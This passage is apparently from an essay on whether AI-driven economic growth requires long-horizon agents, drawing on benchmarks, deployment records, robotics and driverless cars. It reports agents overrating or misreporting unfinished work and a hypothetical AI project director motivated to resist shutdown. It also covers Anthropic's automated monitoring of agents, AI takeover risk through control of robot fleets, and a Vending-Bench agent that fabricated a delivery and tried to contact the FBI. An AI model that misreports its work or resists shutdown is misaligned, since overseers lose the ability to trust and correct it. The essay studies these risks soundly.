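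Agents' Last Exam, a test co-led by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has more recent results. Its 122 public tasks include routing a circuit board, running a genetic analysis and working out why a payment system has failed. A program checks each result against a hidden answer. As of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best pass rate, at 45.9%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro both at 43.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini's average score was 77.4% when partly correct work counted. Agents therefore complete most of the work on many tasks but get some part wrong, which can leave a client with nothing usable.

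### What goes wrong

One group of failures on *Remote Labor Index* involves perception and tools. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety also lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as jobs that are quick for a professional but out of reach for AI. Both depend on hearing or seeing something and reacting to it.

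Other projects fail on quality. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models at redesigning an engagement ring, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless, and the graders would not have accepted the design. Clients may find it hard to write down in advance what makes a ring look professional, which is one reason the graders judge each project as a whole.

Incomplete work is the third problem, and GPT-5.5's bathroom model is an example of that too. Agents also tend to overrate their own work, so they may stop before finishing it. The critic agent was meant to fix this, and it improved the results.

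There is less evidence that agents fail by losing track of the plan. APEX-Agents stops any attempt after 250 steps, because by then the agent is usually repeating itself. Kimi K2 Thinking, the weaker of the two open-source models, hit this limit in 29.8% of its attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, hit it in only 3.2% but scored zero in 40.3%. These figures suggest that the best agents seldom get stuck in a loop, but they don't rule out planning failures, since a zero could come from a bad plan that ended early.

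Vidgen and colleagues also ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard and failures had been random, it would have passed 89% of tasks at least once in eight tries. It passed only 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time, so it failed almost two thirds of the tasks on every attempt. Some tasks seem to need knowledge or skills that the agent lacks and that more attempts would not supply.

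AI systems are also poor at checking this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until it matched the human graders, but it was much too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and operating that software is one of the things agents do worst. This supports the argument by Catalini, Hui and Wu that an AI checker shares the weaknesses of the AI it checks. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for measuring progress.

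For most of these failures, better perception, software use and taste would help more than a longer goal span. A ring design with careless prongs would look just as careless if its designer had goals reaching years ahead. Even on OpenAI's own research tasks, success varied more with the type of work than with its length. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, but their success rate ranged from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs.

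### What one-shot tests leave out

These tests are probably easier than real jobs in ways that matter for agency. In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results. The APEX-Agents instructions even forbid agents to ask for clarification. A real client often doesn't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. On the hospital project, someone judging the ward drawings might learn more from a ten-minute conversation with the nurses than from the brief.

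Agents in these tests also don't need to know a company's history, policies or strategy. Epoch AI uses email to show why such knowledge matters. A language model can easily write a polite reply about a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job, when they are free or what they said last week. METR likewise compares its own tasks to the work of a new employee or outside contractor rather than someone who knows the project. As with the project director's nine-minute call, better records would help with much of this missing knowledge, and an agent would not need a lasting aim to use them.

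*Remote Labor Index* also excludes projects that require interaction with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It therefore covers long tasks but very little slow feedback. An agent that passed all 240 projects would have shown that it could do weeks of work to a brief, but not that it could make a decision and deal with the consequences a year later. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, comes closer to testing that.

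Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but this is harder for work with slow feedback, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports two of METR's new tests of this kind of judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are small samples of one kind of work, but they suggest that AI's judgment may lag behind even on short tasks.

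In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's figures on its staff's tasks, and finds that the length of the tasks AI can do at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. But OpenAI's tasks aren't a random sample of paid work, and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

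If AI did pass these tests, Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers do now. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending 47% of their time on the core work of their professions, 28% on meetings and messages, and the rest on administration, learning and unproductive time. If all of this were equally essential and nobody's other duties changed, the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 would give a 90% rise in output from an AI that did the core work instantly. That is probably too low, because people could use the time they saved to do more of the other work. But the estimate may also assume that the test covers more of the core work than it does, since about a tenth of the consultants' and lawyers' core work is contact with customers, and none of the 480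 tasks includes a customer to talk to.

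## Deployed agents: what people still do

In tests such as APEX-Agents, the agent works alone from a brief, but in a company, people choose what to ask agents for, correct them along the way and decide whether to use the results. Records of this work show which tasks people keep when agents do much of the rest. The best records come from software, because developers store nearly every change they make, with its date and author.

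### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; later agents, which write code alongside the developer; and the newest agents, which work alone on an assigned task until they finish it. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

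The table shows their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools.

| What the developer produces | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (small bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions with a version number) | 1.3 |

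Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that comes after the code is written. People have to integrate each change with everyone else's, review it, and decide when the program is ready to publish. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. Jones and Tonetti assumed 0.5 for the whole economy. A lower elasticity means that an AI planner adds less while people still do the physical work. But 0.25 describes one industry soon after it adopted the tools, and firms usually find more ways round a bottleneck given years to reorganise.

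The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 also exaggerates the problem a little. The seventeenfold increase in lines of code may include a lot of padding, and a team that releases a new version monthly may put more into each one.

Evidence from outside GitHub suggests that the gains shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

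If the apps are poor, developers may need better judgment about what to build, from people or from AI. A system that predicted which apps would attract users could supply some of that judgment without having goals. If customers are slow to discover new apps, a more capable agent would help much less, because customers have limited time to try new software.

### What happened to code review

A company can also get past a human bottleneck by doing less of the human work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests (changes that became part of the company's software) per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

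Developers' output barely changed when the order to use AI went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Some of that rise happened across the whole company for other reasons, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times for the effect of AI. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller effects, and only one of those was even marginally significant. Developers don't seem to have inflated their counts by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

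Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company had AI do much of the reviewing:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had worked at the same rate, its output could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Human checking therefore limited output, and the company got past that limit by lowering the requirement.

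It's hard to tell what harm this did, if any. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages, security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and a flaw might take years to show. The result is weak evidence against Catalini, Hui and Wu's prediction that human checking will hold back AI work, though the company would also see it at first if it were building up the hidden errors they worry about.

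Integration also seems to matter. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older parts. Old code often contains choices whose reasons nobody wrote down, but the newer code also uses more modern technology, which could explain part of the gap.

He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average because this company is a favourable case. It bought AI tools without limits on use, had many new projects and encouraged experiments, and its developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

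Public projects may involve even less human checking. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that take place. People often take part by instructing an agent instead of writing a review themselves, so a count of human reviews can miss some of their supervision.

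### AI research

AI research could matter more for growth than most software, because better AI might speed up research on everything else. Even a modest rise in research productivity made a large difference in Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents had become so good at fixing technical problems that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

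Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might rescue an agent that has gone wrong, or the researcher might just have changed their mind.

OpenAI also classified the text its agents produce by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January 2026, and technical help and monitoring experiments grew a lot by August, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. That small share is weak evidence about who does the planning, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence but may need a million words to build it. OpenAI also says directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

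Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. That leaves nearly two thirds of the work at the "collaborates" level. No area reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that level as one where an AI would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement.

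Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. Models might rate other models' work too generously, and messages written for colleagues may leave out much of what people did. The jump from 1% to 26% could also reflect a fairly small improvement that moved many tasks across the line between two levels. The scale doesn't measure time, so an AI could lead a task that lasts 20 minutes.

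Here too, large gains at individual tasks have turned into smaller gains in progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model sped them up by as much as 12-fold. But after 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence and, with a lot of uncertainty, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

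These figures have different baselines, and METR warned that its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. METR also could not publish much of its evidence, including most of what it considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. METR says readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

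Even so, METR's review is better evidence than most. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies' incentives are also unclear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR visited, and investors like fast progress, but its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

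### Judgment, planning or checking

OpenAI's intervention figures have several possible explanations. A researcher might step in because the agent picked a poor experiment, lost track of the plan after five hours, or reported a broken result as finished.

There is decent evidence that checking holds research back. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Anthropic has automated much of the checking of its agents' conduct. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time. One automated monitor screens every action, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

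Deployed agents also seem to lack judgment about what to work on. Both companies still rely on people for it, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's tests found models weaker at judgment than at coding. Feedback in this part of research is slow and expensive, since a poor choice of training method can use up weeks of computing before anyone notices.

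The records contain the least information about long-term planning. A research programme can last for years, but researchers split it into tasks of hours or days and keep the overall plan themselves, so the records can't show whether agents could maintain that plan.

A system could supply research judgment without long-term aims. It could estimate which of ten experiments is most likely to work and stop there, like the machine that advises an investor. Reaching AL5 would mean also letting it choose the problem and decide whether to deploy, which comes much closer to the properties that worry safety researchers. METR was told that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant and only a little through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If the estimate of doubled progress is roughly right, AI research can speed up a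 great deal while people still choose its direction.

It's unclear how long this can continue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also thinks computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the review and isn't confident in this conclusion.

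### Office work

For other kinds of work, the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people and firms use Claude for, how much autonomy they give it and how often it succeeds. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, as in METR's tests. The company also estimated how much of each occupation Claude can do, adjusting for its failures and the importance of each task. Claude did well in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, two jobs that require very different levels of skill.

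People choose which tasks to bring to Claude, however, and most of the common ones involve coding. They probably avoid long tasks that they expect to fail, so task length could have a stronger effect than appears in the data. Conversations also often end before anyone has used the result.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of about 35 did. He also worked there as a junior economist under President Clinton, writing memos, following economic data and drafting reports. He believes that AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job, leaving tasks such as fetching a new tie for his boss.

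The chair's job, by contrast, is mostly attending meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people, which Furman thinks AI can't do. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, so he thinks most of them are safer from AI than senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

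In Furman's account, a task's length has little to do with whether AI can take it over, since AI can write a report that takes weeks but people still have to hold a one-hour meeting. This is one experienced person's opinion, as he admits, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it. It also describes how to get the same work from fewer people, which may not lead to more useful output, because one president would have to read all the memos even if the council wrote 3.5 times as many.

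Furman's list mixes at least two reasons for keeping people. Building a coalition takes knowledge of what others want and who has power over whom, so an AI that did it alone would probably need strategic awareness. This work does resemble the safety researchers' list. Testifying to Congress is different, because even an AI that gave perfect answers couldn't take responsibility for a policy or lose its job over one. The same may apply to some of OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. Better AI would not replace people in these roles unless the public or the law accepted a machine in them, so they are weak evidence of which abilities AI lacks.

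The difference between checking code and only signing off on it matters when people treat human involvement as a measure of AI's limits. At He and colleagues' company, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, both before and after AI began writing most of the code. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, and others may only have signed off.

### Collaboration instead of delegation

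Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argue that companies shouldn't aim mainly for agents that work alone. They say people currently tend to give an agent a task, walk away, and check the result when they return.

One proposal is to design agents for continuous cooperation with people. A "white-box" agent would show its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person could correct it before a mistake spread. It would also respond quickly enough for a real conversation and accept new directions while it worked. To build agents like this for law or medicine, developers would need records of how professionals reach their results. Programmers have left millions of such records in public code, while most other professions have published little beyond the final documents.

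This design would address the checking problem fairly directly. A reviewer who had steered a 60-line change as the agent wrote it would already understand most of it, whereas He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval. On the hospital project, an architect could question an AI's assumptions about nurses' routes before it drew all the wards. The person would also keep the long-term aim, so the agent's goal span could be short.

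The main drawback of collaborating with agents is the human time it takes. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that an economy with autonomous AI produces more than one where AI only assists, and the number of people available to steer agents limits how many can run if they need constant steering. At OpenAI, agents already do about three days of work for each day a person works, and nobody could closely follow Anthropic's 30,000 agents. Collaboration therefore suits work where the result is hard to check or the person doesn't know in advance what they want. A company would lose a lot by requiring it for work that a test can check.

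Companies may also need many years to learn which work people still need to do. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The benefit came from rearranging the whole factory around power that workers could use anywhere, which took about 40 years. He expects reorganising work around AI to take decades too, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software, though he allows that AI improving itself could break the pattern. If he is right about the pace, much of what looks like missing ability in today's records arises because companies have not had time to reorganise, and agents with longer-term aims would not speed up the reorganisation much.

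## Physical work: what robots and driverless cars show

Even if offices reorganise around AI, someone or something still has to install the oxygen lines in a hospital's ceilings. Of the bottlenecks economists have proposed, physical dexterity most clearly seems to need no long-term planning. If robots could do physical work with goals that end with each job, much of the hoped-for growth could arrive without the kind of agency that worries safety researchers.

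### How much work has to happen in person

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used GPT-4o to label each task in O*NET by whether a person could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% qualified, and people have to do the rest in person. All five of the most important tasks qualified in only 13% of occupations. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages, entirely from home. Barnett suspects the results differ because the earlier study asked what people could manage during a pandemic, when standards for remote services changed.

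The two-thirds figure probably overstates how much work needs dexterity. A kindergarten teacher, for example, has to be in the room, but mostly for reasons other than skilled hands. The figure is also a share of task descriptions rather than of working time, like the hackathon team's 80%, and Barnett checked only a small sample of the labels himself.

Barnett doubts that physical work would hold the economy back much. In early 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, so he infers that remote work can easily replace work in person. This inference seems weak, because many nurses, pipefitters and warehouse staff kept going to work. The small fall in GDP is better evidence that office workers can work from home than that an economy can do without physical work. Barnett himself offers a similar explanation, that people could already do more of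 their work remotely than economists had assumed.

His results depend heavily on this point. In his pessimistic case, where σ is 0.5 and half of the displaced remote workers move into physical jobs, US output roughly doubles. In his optimistic case, where σ is 10, output grows more than tenfold.

### Moravec's paradox

The paradox that Bara built into his growth model is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was "difficult or impossible" to give computers a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this by evolution. Animals have had perhaps a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, so human brains are good enough at walking that it feels easy. People have been reasoning abstractly for less than 100,000 years.

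In the Epoch AI essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. The evolutionary explanation is incomplete because, as Erdil also points out, basic communication is an ancient skill too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

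AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012, and the essay argues that robotics could change just as suddenly.

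Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that people don't post instructions online for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words. A language model can therefore learn little about scrubbing from the web. If this is right, robots will improve as companies record more physical work, and overcoming the obstacle doesn't require longer-term goals.

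*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses the paradox to predict which jobs AI will affect most. Schaal scored 19,000 tasks on features such as tacit knowledge and the amount of data available. Management and science ranked among the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction among the least. On this ranking, AI would reach the hospital's project director before its pipefitters. But the ranking isn't evidence for the paradox, because Schaal built the index on it.

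### What robots can do

Physical Intelligence's robots run on "vision-language-action" models, which receive camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". The model first writes the next small step in words, such as picking up the cup, and then produces movements for the arms 50 times a second.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model improves with practice. The robot attempts a task, an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second model learns from these attempts to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish. The researchers use its predictions to mark which actions helped, and train the robot's model to produce more of those. The table shows the results for a two-armed robot with simple grippers.

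| Task | Time allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso on a professional machine | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | About 90% for the folding and for the labelling |

Practice more than doubled the number of shirts the robot folded and espressos it made successfully per hour. Most of the failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time, although the ten-minute limit was already generous for a job that a practised person can probably do in a minute or two. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, but both runs consisted of short tasks done one after another.

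The scoring in this experiment is an example of a short goal span. The robot loses a point for every step before it finishes, and many points if it fails. Nothing that happens after the attempt can change the score, so training never rewards the robot for gaining resources or staying switched on. A system can learn aims that differ from its reward, but this robot acts only on its current images, joint positions and instruction, which leaves little room for a lasting aim.

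There is less evidence from paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two companies that use its models. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, had a robot work a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave folds laundry for a San Francisco laundromat. *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (RoboHorizon, 2026) reports that Weave's robot ran autonomously 92% of the time and that Ultra's packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. These are the companies' own figures, they don't include a human packing rate for comparison, and Ultra's shift may have been better than usual. Ultra says its fleet is growing towards hundreds of deployments, far fewer than the thousands of robots that Rethink Robotics, an earlier company, sold to factories.

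When a robot gets stuck, a person takes over remotely. If autonomy means the share of time without such help, 96.4% autonomy leaves about 17 minutes of human work in an eight-hour shift. One person could in principle cover more than 20 robots, as long as they didn't all get stuck at once. Robots could therefore relieve much of a physical bottleneck well before they work perfectly, and people could do the remaining work from home.

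### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Rethink Robotics and has built robots for decades, thinks the current approach will fail to produce human-like hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal matter to people. Nobody has worked this out for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but companies train humanoid robots largely on video. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

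His most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. She still lit the match, which also suggests that vision and the remaining senses can make up for much of the lost touch.

The best reply to Brooks comes from his colleague Benjie Holson, whose criticisms of video training Brooks quotes at length. In September 2025, Holson proposed 15 household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots have no force sensors. A camera near the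 gripper shows how far the knife bends or the bread squashes, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

Brooks could still be right about humanoids. The robots averaged only 52% success on these challenges, and they had grippers rather than fingers, which made two of the hardest tasks physically impossible. Holson thinks a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids.

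Brooks suspects that people follow a plan when they use their hands and adjust it by touch, so robots may have to learn to plan sequences of small steps. Physical Intelligence's newer model already uses such steps. In *π0.7* (2026), a robot with no training on the task tried to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer and got only part of the way. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the researchers then trained a separate model to supply the steps. According to BusinessGhana, a researcher told a reporter that half an hour of rewording the instructions had raised success in an early air fryer experiment from 5% to 95%. Dexterity may well require planning, but over seconds or minutes.

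### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better test than laundry, because they already do valuable work among strangers on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The fleet has since reached more than 4 million miles a week.

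Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It reports a difference of 55 serious crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to make the 95% figure precise. The 82% figure is more precise because it implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for human drivers.

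An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although it did worse than human drivers in Austin (reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Crash statistics also miss some kinds of harm, such as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 (The Verge Today, 2026).

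A driverless car has some of the properties on the safety researchers' list. It predicts what other drivers will do, chooses a path and reroutes when a street is closed, so it probably meets Carlsmith's fairly low bar for agentic planning. But driving doesn't require strategic awareness. The car has to understand cyclists and traffic lights, and it would drive no better if it knew that Waymo could withdraw it from service. Driving well also gives it no skill at hacking or persuasion.

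A driverless car's goal can end when the passenger gets out. If the car faced the same one-in-a-thousand daily chance of shutdown that gave the AI project director a motive to resist, the chance of an interruption during a 20-minute trip would be about one in 72,000, so the car would gain almost nothing by preventing it. The car that blocked the ambulance did harm through poor judgment, much like Carlsmith's faulty electricity grid, and engineers can correct a fault like that without the car resisting.

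The business needs long-term aims, but they can stay with the people who decide which cities to enter and how many cars to buy. If Waymo gave those decisions to software that tried to maximise rides over ten years, that software would match the risk list much more closely than any of the cars do.

Driving may be an unusually favourable case for automation, because each trip is short and it is soon clear whether the car has arrived safely. Even so, Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, and Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He attributes the delay to the time it takes to make such a system reliable, which is a different problem from giving it longer-term goals.

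### Where long-term planning could come back in

A general household or construction robot might need to plan over days. To renovate a bathroom, it would have to remember which pipes it had closed off, order tiles and wait for the adhesive to dry. Current robots are far from this. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

But the main obstacle may be carrying out each step reliably, rather than planning. A day's work might consist of 48 ten-minute steps, each of which has to succeed. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps, about as often as the box-folding robot, would finish the day without a failure only 0.6% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 95% of the time. Holson says language models could already list the steps for making tea two or three years ago, and that picking up the teapot was the hard part. A site manager's schedule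 and a record of finished steps would supply much of the rest of the plan, and the robot could have no goal beyond the tile it is laying. Negotiating with suppliers and calming the homeowner would require more, but that is the project director's work again, and a separate system or a person could do it.

Long-horizon agency could also be needed earlier, in the research behind robots. Robotics already uses general-purpose AI. For example, Physical Intelligence builds its models on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. If the next advances come from AI agents that run research programmes, growth from robots might depend on long-horizon agents even though the robots themselves are not.

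How much capable AI research agents could speed up robotics depends on what limits the field. If Brooks is right, researchers still have to discover how to record touch and how to learn plans for the hands, and such agents might save years. If the main shortage is data, they would help less. Holson says each step towards robots that work in unfamiliar places seems to take about ten times as much data, and people collect most of it by operating robots by hand. An AI researcher could find ways to learn from less data, but it would still have to wait for people to record it. The recent results fit the data explanation somewhat better, because Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of Holson's challenges once its model had learned from many other robots. A copy without that robot experience completed none of them.

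The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that large numbers of robots would give more power to any system that directs them. An AI system without robots needs people to repair its power supply or move its computers, and those people can refuse. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that runs its models in the cloud to control customers' own robots, so machines at many companies could soon depend on one provider. The company also promotes its newer model's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, which is just as useful to a system with bad aims.

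A long-horizon agent directing robots would gain very little from an arm bolted to a laundry table, more from a fleet of cars, and a great deal from the millions of general-purpose humanoids that some companies hope to build. The safety of robots with short goals therefore depends on who or what can send them instructions, and on whether someone standing next to them can switch them off. A government that restricted long-horizon agents but let robots spread could get much of the growth from physical work. However, a long-horizon agent that appeared later would have far more machines to use.

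## Experiments: do longer and more strategic tasks bring misconduct?

An AI system that runs a business has many more chances to cheat people than a robot arm that folds laundry, because it can lie to suppliers, withhold refunds or fix prices with a competitor. If Carlsmith and Soares are right, such a system should be more likely to misbehave as its goals extend further into the future. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by putting AI models into invented shops, offices and election campaigns, where lies do no harm and the same situation can be repeated many times.

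### Early agents lost the thread

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave AI agents a simulated vending machine to run. Both work at Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI by having it manage businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash, while a second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the shelves. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula works out how many customers buy at each price.

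Each step of the game is easy, but Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether an agent could keep doing easy things for months, so they let each run continue for up to 2,000 messages. They ran nine models five times each and scored them by final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the game, playing for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

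In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, so the second agent had nothing to put in the machine. Sonnet then sent notices that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

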